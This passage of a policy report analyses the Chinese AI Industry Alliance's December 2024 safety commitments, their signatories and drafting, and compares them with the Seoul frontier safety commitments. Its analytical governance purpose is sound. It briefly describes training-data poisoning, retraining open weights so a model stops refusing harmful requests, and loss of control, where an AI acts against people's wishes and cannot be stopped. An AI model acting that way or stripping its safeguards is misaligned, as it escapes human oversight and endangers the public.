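# China's December 2024 AI Safety Commitments: A State-Linked Route for Frontier Safety Frameworks

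## Frontier safety frameworks, the Seoul commitments and Chinese developers in 2024

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺), a set of six voluntary pledges. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China, a consortium that works under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, issued the text. Seven months earlier, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments had announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, whose signatories promised to write and publish frontier safety frameworks. Only one Chinese company signed at the time. The December pledges are of interest mainly because they might have brought the practices in such frameworks to Chinese developers by a domestic route.

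### How a frontier safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is a public document in which an AI developer names dangerous capability thresholds, describes the tests for them, and states what it will do when a model reaches one. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models of the day. These documents also have other names. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "frontier safety policies", and Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, calls its own a Responsible Scaling Policy.

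Frontier safety frameworks use conditional reasoning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that can meaningfully help novices make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If tests find that ability, the developer adds stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. According to Zhang and colleagues, Holden Karnofsky set out the general form of these "if-then commitments" in 2024. He argued that they let companies prepare for catastrophic risks without first agreeing on whether such risks are imminent.

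The "if" is a capability threshold, a stated level of model ability that calls for added safeguards or a halt. Most frameworks cover the weapons just named, cyberattacks, and autonomous behaviour, which can include a model's ability to automate AI research. OpenAI's framework has two levels: "High", at which a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical", at which it could create unprecedented ones. Because a threshold describes what a model can do, a model may cross one before anyone has misused it.

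Developers run dangerous capability evaluations to find out whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Some consist of questions that test for hazardous knowledge, and others of long tasks that the model has to carry out step by step as an agent. "Uplift" studies measure how much the model adds to what people could already do with other tools. The results are often hard to interpret. In the post introducing version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low. Yet these tests are too weak to show that the risk is high, and laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. In May 2025, Anthropic could not clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the relevant threshold, so it switched on the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

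Some safeguards, such as classifiers that screen requests and answers for weapons-related content, restrict what users can get from a model. Others protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters. Developers apply stricter safeguards at higher thresholds and commonly reassess the remaining risk once the safeguards are in place.

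A framework may also include a halt commitment, a promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the developer cannot keep below the threshold. These commitments vary widely in the framework versions that Bengio and colleagues compare. Meta rules out releasing a model at its "High" level and stops development at "Critical". OpenAI halts further development of a "Critical" model until specified safeguards exist. Amazon promises only to withhold public deployment until it has appropriate mitigations, and Nvidia requires a detailed assessment, approved by an independent committee, for models with the highest risk score. A company can therefore have thresholds, tests and safeguards without saying when development must stop.

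### From company policy to law

Anthropic published the first framework, which it developed with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, on 19 September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic hoped that rivals would introduce similar policies, and reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within a few months.

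Such copying is peer emulation, meaning that a company adopts a practice because its rivals have it. The evidence for it here is the order of events and Anthropic's own account, but neither is enough to distinguish imitation from a response to pressures that all three companies faced at the same time.

By December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks, none of them Chinese. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gave all twelve low scores against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Many commitments were too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would decide, or to determine afterwards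 whether it had kept them.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The company explained that capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no single company could easily meet the requirements at the higher levels. The new version of its policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends to the whole industry, and adds public but non-binding safety goals and regular risk reports. In April 2026 the company clarified in its online version history (Anthropic, 2026) that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, a freedom that any developer has and a much weaker commitment than its 2023 pledge.

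Lawmakers have meanwhile begun to require frontier safety frameworks. Under the European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers write a "Safety and Security Framework" with risk tiers based on measurable capabilities. The code is voluntary, but as Zhang and colleagues explain, developers of models with systemic risk can use it to show that they comply with binding duties under the EU's AI Act, and those that do not sign must show this by other means. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework, but lets them set their own thresholds. New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty from 1 January 2027.

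### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments tried to spread frontier safety frameworks by bringing companies together and inviting them to sign a common text. They did this at the AI Seoul Summit, which followed a first summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. On the Seoul summit's opening day, 21 May, the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) named sixteen companies that had agreed. They included most of the leading American developers, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, and one Chinese company, Zhipu.

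The text, which survives in full in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy, has two layers. In an opening paragraph the signatories affirm a list of practices that already counted as good conduct in the industry:

- red-teaming, in which testers inside and outside the company attack a model to expose severe and novel threats;
- work toward sharing information;
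- investment in cybersecurity and in protection against insiders, to keep unreleased model weights safe;
- incentives for third parties to find and report vulnerabilities;
- tools that let users recognise AI-generated audio and images;
- public reporting of a model's capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses;
- research on the risks that frontier models pose to society;
- the use of frontier models to help with the world's greatest challenges.

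A company could do everything on this list without setting a capability threshold. Thresholds appear in the second layer, which has eight numbered commitments under three headings: managing risk (I to V), accountability (VI), and transparency (VII and VIII).

| Commitment | What a signatory undertakes to do |
|---|---|
| I | Assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training; consider outside evaluations as appropriate |
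| II | Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated; explain the choice, give examples, and monitor how close a model is to a breach |
| III | Describe how safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds, including security for unreleased weights |
| IV | Lay down a procedure for a model that meets or exceeds a threshold; in the extreme, do not develop or deploy it |
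| V | Keep investing in the ability to carry out I to IV, and take account of emerging science and standards |
| VI | Maintain internal governance, with assigned roles and sufficient resources |
| VII | Inform the public about implementation, with exceptions for added risk and sensitive commercial information; share more detail with trusted actors |
| VIII | Explain what part, if any, outsiders play in assessing risks, the framework, and the company's adherence to it |

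Commitments I to IV closely match the parts of a framework, namely tests, thresholds, safeguards and a halt. Signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations could not keep risks below the thresholds. They also agreed to demonstrate their compliance by publishing a safety framework on severe risks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Publication by that date was the only promise an outsider could check without access to a company's internal records.

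The rest of the text gives companies wide discretion. Each signatory sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has breached them. It may define the thresholds by model capabilities, estimated risk, existing safeguards or deployment setting, as long as it is possible to assess whether a breach has occurred. The text contains no penalty for breaking a commitment.

Where the Seoul commitments mention input on thresholds, or confidential information that a company should share with trusted actors, they refer to the company's "home government", meaning the government of the country where it has its headquarters. For a Chinese signatory this is the Chinese government, so the text did not require such a company to share confidential information with the British or South Korean governments. China itself was not among the 27 countries that, together with the EU, separately agreed on the summit's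 final day to work toward shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, according to the law firm Freshfields.

### The Chinese signatories and the companies that stayed out

Zhipu, a developer of large language models, signed the commitments with the original group in May 2024. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, said in the British announcement that ensuring AI safety was a crucial responsibility. Several Chinese experts also welcomed the commitments in that announcement. Yi Zeng, director of the Center for Long-term AI, made the most substantive comments. He wanted developers to share their experience of risk assessment so that companies and countries would not repeat one another's mistakes, and he called for interoperable thresholds.

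MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul commitments later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the official page for the text, records that officials added further organisations on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as MiniMax, 01.AI, Nvidia and the American start-up Magic. These additions brought the total to twenty. The two Chinese companies may have agreed somewhat before they were listed, but on the public record they joined about two months after the December signing in China and three days before the Paris summit, when the promised frameworks were due. None of the three Chinese signatories had published one when Zhang and colleagues reviewed the field in 2026.

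Some of China's most important developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, were missing from the list. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit confirmed governments and organisations* lists Alibaba and Tencent as participants in the earlier summit at Bletchley Park. Scott Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that the creators of the Seoul commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit, once they saw how much the effort would need them. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) adds that the companies' absence did not necessarily reflect a lack of interest.

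Singer does not name the companies or describe their replies, so it is unclear whether they refused, ran out of time, or waited for a signal from Beijing that never came. It is also unclear whether the obstacle was the content of the commitments or the governments behind them, though his article suggests possible reasons for each. He suggests that Chinese policy could treat red lines as too restrictive when the government wants to show that it embraces AI, but he is explaining the wording of the later Chinese pledges, not the decisions of May 2024. He also observes that governance ideas gain lasting legitimacy in China from having Chinese roots, which could have counted against commitments sponsored by foreign governments. Beijing launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the British-led declaration at Bletchley Park. Zhipu did sign the Seoul commitments,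 so neither obstacle was insurmountable, but one start-up's decision is weak evidence about much larger companies.

If foreign sponsorship was the obstacle, a Chinese body with official backing could have persuaded companies to sign much the same text, including the thresholds and the commitment to halt. But if companies were reluctant to bind themselves to stop, that body would have had to drop the halt commitment to get as many signatures. The open question is whether a domestic alliance with state ties could spread the practices of a frontier safety framework among Chinese developers, or only the more familiar practices from the opening list.

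## How the alliance, its secretariat and the industry ministry work together

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China (AIIA) connects the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) with several hundred companies. One of the ministry's research institutes, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), runs the alliance's secretariat. Member companies sit on working groups and submit products for testing. The alliance's December 2024 commitments reached Chinese developers by this route, and how much weight they carry depends partly on how each of these bodies can help or harm a company.

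### Founders, members and officers

The alliance held its inauguration on 13 October 2017. A deputy director of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said there that companies and institutes urgently needed to unite to improve the whole industry chain (Cheng, 2017, *China calls for AI alliance*). Luong and Arnold (2021), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*, name four central bodies behind the founding: the commission, MIIT, the Ministry of Science and Technology, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet. The introduction to New America's *Translation* (2019) of an early alliance text gives the leading role to CAICT instead. The two accounts are compatible, since Sheehan (2024) writes in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* that several ministries wanted the alliance and that CAICT leads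 it in practice.

Luong and Arnold found 567 named members on the alliance's list in March 2020, including 511 companies, 31 academic institutions and 21 government entities. The alliance has three tiers of membership, and the state's share grows toward the top. State-owned enterprises and government bodies made up 9 percent of ordinary members, 19 percent of board members and nearly half of the vice-chairs. According to New America, the vice-chairs in 2019 also included the large private technology companies Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, all of which signed the alliance commitments five years later. It is less clear whether every signatory was a member, since DeepSeek did not exist when Luong and Arnold collected their list.

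CAICT and the alliance share senior staff. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is also the alliance's secretary-general. Shi Lin, a director at CAICT, heads the alliance's Safety and Security Governance Committee, which dates from September 2023. The committee's Chinese name uses *anquan* (安全), which means both safety and security. A former vice minister of MIIT, Wang Jiangping, chairs the alliance's strategic committee, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation. SESEC's *AIIA Partners with MIIT/TC01 and CCSA/TC602 to Advance AI Standardization* describes a plenary meeting in April 2026 at which a serving deputy director general of MIIT presented the ministry's five priorities for AI, with manufacturing as the main field of application.

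The alliance is state-linked in that ministries created it, an institute under one of them runs it, and state bodies hold many of its highest seats, but its pledges are not law. Luong and Arnold think it reasonable to assume that the alliance follows the central government's priorities where these differ from the industry's. They base this on the alliance's leadership and activities rather than on a recorded case of officials overruling the companies, and they note that even state-owned enterprises do not follow every order from above.

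### What CAICT can offer a company

CAICT has tested AI systems as a third party since 2018. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese institutions whose work resembles that of the British and American AI safety institutes, reports that by March 2024 CAICT had evaluated more than 60 models from more than 30 organisations, including Huawei, Baidu, Zhipu and MiniMax. Several experts consulted for the survey said companies take part partly because a good score helps them sell. Sheehan says the certificates that CAICT and the alliance award for many kinds of AI product similarly help companies market to government buyers and give some idea of where regulation is heading, though they do not fully protect a company from the law.

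CAICT also helps to draft standards, houses an MIIT laboratory for AI evaluation, and contributes to policy and legislation. Its experts often publish articles explaining the ministry's view of current issues. A company active in the alliance therefore deals with people who may write the standard for its product, test the product against it, and advise the ministry on what to require next. These contacts probably matter more to a large developer than the money the alliance can direct toward its members. The winner of a medical AI competition that the alliance ran in 2018 received 500,000 yuan in cash, 6 million yuan in research subsidies over three years, and a 20 million yuan investment from a state-backed fund. Those sums could decide whether a start-up survives, but they would make little difference to Alibaba or Tencent.

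CAICT's main safety tool before December 2024 was the AI Safety Benchmark, which it built with the alliance's safety committee. The benchmark contains 400,000 questions in Chinese. In the first round, early in 2024, eight models answered 7,343 questions in twelve categories, including gender bias, pornographic content, dangerous chemicals and "anti-human tendencies". CAICT gave each model two scores. The responsibility score was the share of questions that the model answered accurately and appropriately, and the safety score also counted refusals. CAICT published the scores without saying which model received which score.

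A model that knows how to make a chemical weapon but reliably refuses to explain it would get a high safety score on this benchmark, whereas a dangerous capability evaluation is meant to reveal that knowledge. The benchmark's "bottom lines and red lines" category covers politically sensitive and illegal content, not capability thresholds.

CAICT and the alliance had nevertheless come across frontier safety frameworks. In March 2024, two months before the Seoul summit, CAICT and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, began collecting examples of good practice in managing frontier risks through the alliance's safety committee. Their list included red-teaming, protection of model weights, and "responsible extension plans", which *Chinese AISI Counterparts* takes to mean policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anything missing from the December commitments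 is therefore unlikely to be due to ignorance of such frameworks.

### How a self-discipline pledge is made

The best-documented example of the procedure is the 2019 Joint Pledge on Artificial Intelligence Industry Self-Discipline. The alliance published a draft on 31 May and invited comments from members and the public until 30 June. Article 18 of the draft made the alliance responsible for writing, revising and interpreting the pledge. Companies, universities, research institutes and industry organisations could sign. The text had no penalties, but signatories agreed to obey existing law and accept "society's supervision".

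Much less is known about the December 2024 commitments. Singer reports that the alliance led the effort, that CAICT announced the result, and that the commitments had the implicit backing of important parts of the government. He does not say who wrote the text, which companies were invited, or whether any declined. The table separates the documented steps from those inferred from the alliance's structure and earlier practice.

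| Step | Documented for December 2024 | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | The alliance led the effort | MIIT officials knew of it and at least did not object |
| Drafting | Some of the wording matches the Seoul commitments | CAICT staff wrote the draft, probably through Shi Lin's committee |
| Consultation | No known record | The larger companies saw the draft and could ask for changes |
| Invitation | Seventeen companies signed | The alliance approached leading model developers and its most prominent members |
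| Announcement | CAICT made the commitments public, and the signatories' names are known | The publicity was part of the reward for signing |

Signing probably placed little burden on the companies. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), a database entry for the text, describes the commitments as encouragement for self-regulation, and a company that breaks them faces no legal penalty. A company that signs does take on some risk to its reputation and the expense of any work it had not already planned. In return, it can show the ministry, its customers and foreign observers that it takes safety seriously.

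The consequences of refusing to sign are harder to estimate. Some Chinese governments tie money to alliance membership. Hangzhou reserves certain research subsidies for companies that participate in its local technology alliance. A leading developer might also worry about its standing with MIIT, which co-signs binding rules on algorithms. But there is no known case of a company losing a subsidy, certificate or contract because it did not sign the December text. Not signing was ordinary for a member, since the alliance had more than 500 corporate members in 2020 and only seventeen companies signed. But most members had no large model to make promises about. Alibaba's or Baidu's absence from the list would have been conspicuous, and that may have been almost the only pressure on them to sign.

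### The precedent of 2019 and 2020

Singer argues that the alliance's involvement has foreshadowed regulation before. In his account, working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations in 2019 and 2020 and created an Industry Self-Discipline Joint Pledge (行业自律公约). The recommendations, he says, became the basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If he is right, the December 2024 commitments could be an early version of binding law.

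His description could fit two documents. One is the general Joint Pledge of May 2019, whose eighteen articles cover fairness, privacy, transparency and human control over AI systems. They don't mention recommendation algorithms or deepfakes, but they include a call for explainable systems. The later rules on recommendation algorithms gave users a right to an explanation when an algorithm has a major effect on their rights, but this similarity is too general to show where the provision came from.

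Sheehan reports that in early 2019 the Cyberspace Administration asked the alliance to set up a Cyberspace Technical Committee. CAICT led the committee with Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Shi Lin was in charge of this one too. The committee held workshops with academics, think tanks and the big internet platforms. It also drafted a separate pledge for recommendation algorithms, in which companies promised to protect user data, respect users' right to choose and spread "a positive and healthy online culture". By 2020 the alliance had turned the committee's technical requirements for news recommendation into an official test and certificate.

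The Cyberspace Administration published draft rules on recommendation algorithms in August 2021, and the final version took effect in March 2022. The rules gave users the right to switch recommendations off and required companies to "actively transmit positive energy". Both provisions resemble promises in the committee's pledge. But the regulator had already issued broader rules on online content in December 2019, telling platforms to promote "positive" information and to respect users' right to make selections. Sheehan dates the pledge only to the committee's first year of work, so it may have come before or after the 2019 rules.

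The sequence for deepfakes fits Singer's claim even less well. In November 2019, the Cyberspace Administration released rules that required conspicuous labels on false audio and video made with deep learning. They took effect on 1 January 2020, as Adams notes in *Chinese Government Makes Publishing Deepfakes a Crime*. The alliance's committee only began to collect examples of deepfake technology from companies that same month. The committee may well have influenced the fuller rules of 2022, but the labelling duty was in place before its survey began.

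Other parts of the rules came from elsewhere, and their origins are better documented. Advisers who helped draft the rules on recommendation algorithms told Sheehan that a magazine article about exploited food-delivery riders had prompted the provisions on workers. The competition authority probably asked for the article on monopolies. The central term in the rules on deepfakes, "deep synthesis", came from a May 2020 report by Tencent's research institute, which hoped to make the technology sound less sinister. Regulators adopted the term along with a much broader definition of what they would regulate, which shows that companies can influence the state outside the alliance, though not always to their advantage.

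There is still a good case that the committee contributed something, because the Cyberspace Administration has limited technical expertise and may consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation, and the committee gave it a place to try out ideas with the companies concerned. Sheehan treats the committee's work as a preview of the rules, a more cautious claim than Singer's. The pledge and the regulation both came from the regulator's wish to control online content, so the pledge could have come first without causing the regulation. No one has traced any provision in either set of rules to the alliance alone.

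The 2019 precedent also only partly matches the December 2024 case. In 2019, the body that later wrote the rules had commissioned the alliance's work. Singer describes the 2024 commitments as involving MIIT and CAICT, and does not indicate that the Cyberspace Administration asked for them. Anyone who expects the commitments to become law based on the 2019 precedent has to assume that a different regulator will take them up or that MIIT will act on them itself.

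### The limits of the channel, and the contrast with Seoul

The alliance cannot license a model, fine a developer or take a product off the market. The Cyberspace Administration has much stronger powers. In 2018, it objected to content recommended by the news app Toutiao and ordered app stores to block downloads for three weeks, and the app's founder apologised publicly. It also requires providers whose algorithms can sway public opinion or mobilise people to file information with its algorithm registry and assess their own security. The alliance can offer a certificate or a committee seat, and presumably withhold them, but a developer can stay in business without either.

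Chinese developers and officials also meet to discuss safety outside the alliance. The government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory leads a working group on safety evaluations within an association that the Cyberspace Administration manages. Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba's cloud business belong to the group. A company that wants to know what the Cyberspace Administration will require has good reason to follow that group more closely than a pledge linked to the industry ministry.

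For both the alliance commitments and the Seoul commitments, a government or government-linked body brought companies together around a common text and invited them to sign. In Seoul, two governments did this under their own names. Most of the companies they approached had their headquarters in other countries, and neither government could do much to reward or punish a Chinese developer. MIIT worked through CAICT, an intermediary that Chinese companies already knew. CAICT had tested many of their models and would keep meeting their staff in working groups long after the announcement.

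That continuing relationship is the alliance's main advantage as a broker, because it can go back to the signatories and ask what they have done. It also gives CAICT a reason to be lenient, since its evaluations depend on companies volunteering. The anonymous scores in the first round of the AI Safety Benchmark are consistent with leniency, although CAICT may have had other reasons for withholding the names. The British and South Korean governments had no such routine contact with most of their signatories, but they asked for a published document by a fixed date, so anyone could see who missed it.

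## What the seventeen companies promised

CAICT, the alliance's secretariat, drafted the December 2024 commitments and released them through the alliance, according to its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance. The English version, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), is roughly 500 words long and consists of a preamble, six numbered commitments and a list of the first companies to sign.

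The exact day and occasion of the signing are uncertain. The AGORA database dates the text 1 December 2024, a Sunday, but this may only be a placeholder for the month. It also dates the *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* 1 September 2024, although TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, released it on 9 September. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the previous year, reports the alliance's announcement but gives only the month.

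In the preamble, the companies adopt the commitments as their "code of conduct" and accept "the oversight of all stakeholders". They name no body to exercise this oversight and set no dates for fulfilling the commitments.

### Who signed, and who did not

The list gives the companies' legal names, some translated into English so literally that well-known companies are hard to recognise. "DeepQuest", for example, is a translation of DeepSeek's Chinese name, 深度求索.

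| Type | Signatories, with the listed name where it is hard to recognise |
|---|---|
| Start-ups that develop frontier models | DeepSeek ("Beijing DeepQuest"), Zhipu, MiniMax ("Shanghai Xiyu"), 01.AI ("Beijing Zero One Everything") |
| Platforms and large technology groups | Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, Ant Group, ByteDance ("Beijing Volcano Engine") |
| State telecoms | China Mobile, China Telecom's AI subsidiary |
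| Vision, speech, security and business-software firms | SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek, 360 Security Technology, 4Paradigm |

The types overlap because several of the large groups also train frontier models. Singer wrote in January 2025 that Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on a range of benchmarks. ByteDance signed through its cloud business, Volcano Engine, and it is unclear from the text whether the promises cover models built by other parts of ByteDance.

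Several prominent developers did not sign, including Moonshot AI, StepFun, Baichuan and ModelBest. Moonshot's absence is the most striking, because Singer names it alongside DeepSeek as the maker of a reasoning model that competed with OpenAI's o1. Alibaba, which backs Moonshot, signed, but its signature does not commit Moonshot. China Unicom, the third of the big state telecoms, did not sign either.

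The companies that did not sign may have cared about safety as much as those that did. At a conference in Beijing in June 2024, according to Concordia AI, Baichuan's chief executive compared artificial general intelligence to nuclear bombs in its potential to cause human extinction. Moonshot's chief executive raised the possibility of a model with intentions of its own. Whether the alliance invited either company is unknown. By January 2026 CAICT counted 22 signatories but did not name the five newcomers, so some of the absent developers may have signed since.

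### How *anquan* affects the text

The commitments use one Chinese word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". In English, safety usually means that a system does not cause harm, and security means protection against attackers. English translators have to choose between the two words, and those who translated the commitments chose inconsistently.

The evidence comes from the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), a revised version that CnAISDA, a network of Chinese institutions, issued in Chinese and English in July 2025. Much of its English matches the December text, so the Chinese behind those passages was probably the same or very close. The Chinese phrases below come from this revised version. In it, 安全风险基线 is translated as "security and safety risk baselines", where the December English has only "safety risk baselines". The December text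 also has companies assess "security risks" that include bias and discrimination, which few English speakers would call security problems.

Because *anquan* is such a broad word, a company with a cybersecurity department could argue that it already has an *anquan* team. CAICT's 2026 report questions whether existing systems for information, network and data security are adequate for AI. Conventional data-security rules, for instance, often don't cover where training data came from or how the company cleaned it. The report adds that in large companies the people responsible for AI safety usually work in one business unit and have trouble influencing the rest of the group.

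### Commitment I: teams, baselines and open-source releases

Under Commitment I, each company promises to appoint a leader for AI safety and security, set up a specialised team, manage risks throughout development and deployment, and outline how it will identify and reduce those risks. An outsider could check whether a company has announced a leader or published an outline. The company decides how large the team is, whom the leader reports to, and whether the leader or the team can delay a release.

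The companies also promise to "proactively define realistic safety risk baselines", which is the closest the text comes to a capability threshold. The Chinese, 符合实际需求的安全风险基线, literally means baselines "that meet actual needs". "Realistic" suggests a baseline that a company can achieve, while the Chinese ties it to what the situation requires. Both versions let each company choose whether to measure a model's abilities, the share of harmful answers or the security of its servers, and decide what happens when a model fails to meet the baseline.

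CAICT uses "baseline" (基线) in more than one sense. In the 2026 report, it can mean the minimum security requirements that a company sets at the design stage. CAICT also uses the word when describing OpenAI's framework, under which, by CAICT's account, OpenAI deploys only models it rates as medium risk or lower. A signatory could therefore fulfil the promise with a baseline that works like a capability threshold or with a checklist.

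The drafters could have used a more precise term, "risk thresholds" (风险阈值). CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a report on AI risk governance from the same month as the commitments, uses it to describe the Seoul commitments. CAICT may have preferred "baselines" to avoid the halt that the Seoul commitments attach to thresholds, or because the word is familiar from cybersecurity. The report's advice to companies is stricter than the December commitments, which contain no equivalent. Under that advice, a company should postpone or cancel deployment if a high-priority risk would seriously affect a particular use and the company cannot reduce it soon. Each company would still rank its own risks and decide how much risk it finds acceptable.

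In Commitment I, the companies also promise to "adopt appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives". Developers who release a model as open source usually publish its weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Singer points out that Chinese products such as DeepSeek's are especially competitive in open source, so the promise concerns a central part of several signatories' business.

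The Chinese, 开源时采取相应的安全措施, is closer to "take corresponding safety measures when open-sourcing". This places the duty at release, the last moment the developer has full control. Afterwards, the developer cannot recall the weights or stop people from retraining the model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. CAICT's 2026 report acknowledges that simple back-end protections are hard to apply to open models.

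The report also gives an example of a danger that arises after release. When people ran DeepSeek's models with Ollama, a program for running models on their own machines, it left a network port open without authentication, so attackers could reach the service remotely. It is unclear whether "appropriate" measures would include protecting users against a weakness in someone else's software. The word could cover anything from a warning in the licence to months of testing and a decision to keep the weights private. Outsiders can download an open model and test it, but they have no agreed standard for judging whether the developer did enough.

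### Commitments II to IV: testing, data and infrastructure

Commitment II requires specialists to red-team models before their "release or update". When testing large models, companies give priority to general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and to performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. Such tests could show whether a medical assistant gives reliable advice, but not necessarily whether the same model could help someone make a weapon.

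A promise of "red-teaming" also does not guarantee a dangerous capability evaluation. CAICT's 2024 report uses the term both for attempts to provoke harmful answers and for scanning source code and third-party libraries for vulnerabilities and back doors. Outsiders can test a model once it is public, but only the company's records would show what testing the company did beforehand. The company picks the testers and the pass mark, and it may release a model that does badly.

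Chinese regulation already required some testing. Under rules from July 2023, developers must register chatbots and image generators that they offer to the public. Concordia AI describes the process as demanding: the developer tests the model against a bank of questions and gives regulators access before deployment. Regulators had registered 302 systems by the end of 2024. The process concentrates on content, discrimination and other domestic concerns, so Commitment II as written covers more, particularly reasoning and decision-making. Still, a company that had just registered a chatbot would already have done some of the testing that Commitment II calls for.

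In Commitment III, which covers data, companies promise to detect and deal with poisoning, in which an attacker plants false or malicious examples in the training data to change how a model behaves. They also promise to encrypt operational data and restrict access to business secrets, private information and users' uploads. In the Chinese version, the commitment ends with a promise to prevent models from unlawfully revealing those secrets, private information and uploads. The English version, "prevent unauthorized outputs by AI models", looks like a more general limit on what models may produce. Outsiders can try to get a model to reveal such data, but they cannot see how carefully the company screens its training data.

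Under Commitment IV, companies promise to protect the software and hardware that run their AI systems. They agree to carry out regular penetration tests, in which testers attack a company's own systems to find weaknesses. They also agree to set emergency procedures, assign responsibilities for handling incidents, and make improvements afterwards. Companies undertake to "identify and report security vulnerabilities", but the text does not specify who should receive the reports. A security researcher might find an exposed server, but outsiders cannot see the test results or the emergency plan unless the company publishes them.

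Most of this is ordinary good practice for a cloud provider. Neither the data commitment nor the infrastructure commitment mentions model weights, although a company could count them as part of the infrastructure it protects.

### Commitments V and VI: disclosure and frontier research

Commitment V is the easiest to check because anyone can look for the documents involved. Companies promise to disclose their safety and security measures, to describe a model's capabilities, fields of use and limitations, and to inform the public of potential risks through "model documentation, service agreements, or others". But each company chooses how much to include, and a few general sentences in a service agreement would arguably satisfy the commitment. The text does not expressly call for test results or the baselines from Commitment I.

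Here the English version uses "capabilities", while the Chinese uses 功能 ("functions"), which suggests a product description more than an account of what a model could do if misused. But the Chinese wording on sharing this information, "publicly disclose" (公开披露), is firmer than the English "provide clear information".

In Commitment VI, companies promise to "vigorously advance frontier safety and security research", to share their findings, and to build systems that help with pressing social problems. Outsiders can check for this research by counting published papers. Concordia AI looked for company laboratories where at least one researcher had been lead senior author of three or more papers on frontier safety. It found two in May 2024 and five at the end of the year. Some companies were therefore doing such research before they promised it. The commitment specifies no budget or amount of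 research, so almost any published work could satisfy it.

Commitment VI includes a clause on assessing risks, including "uncontrollable elements in frontier applications". Its examples are agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions such as running code, and embodied intelligence, meaning AI in robots and other machines. The clause could refer to loss of control as frontier safety researchers use the term, where an AI system acts against people's wishes and they cannot stop it. It could also refer to anything an operator fails to predict, such as a robot arm that moves unexpectedly or an agent that deletes the wrong file.

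The original Chinese was probably 不可控因素, an everyday expression for factors beyond one's control, which would favour the milder reading. The clause's position, directly after bias and discrimination, also favours that reading. CAICT's 2024 report uses "loss of control" in both senses. It lists loss of control alongside wrong decisions as a fault that causes operational risks, and elsewhere cites the Bletchley Declaration's warning that unintended loss of control could be catastrophic.

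On either reading, the companies promise only to assess the problem, not to withhold an agent they find they cannot control. The July 2025 revision replaces the clause with a commitment to assess and prevent misuse in high-risk scenarios.

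## How the commitments compare with the Seoul text

The Seoul commitments and the alliance commitments differ most in what a company must do once it finds that a model is dangerous. The Seoul text links tests to thresholds, thresholds to safeguards, and failed safeguards to a halt. The alliance text has tests and safeguards but no rule that connects them. The quotations below come from AGORA's copy of the Seoul commitments and the China AI Industry Alliance's English version of the alliance commitments.

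| Element | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Alliance commitments, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models" | AI models in general, with priority tests for "large models in particular" |
| Risks named | "severe risks" and "societal risks", but no particular weapon or harm | "data poisoning"; "biases, discrimination, or uncontrollable elements" |
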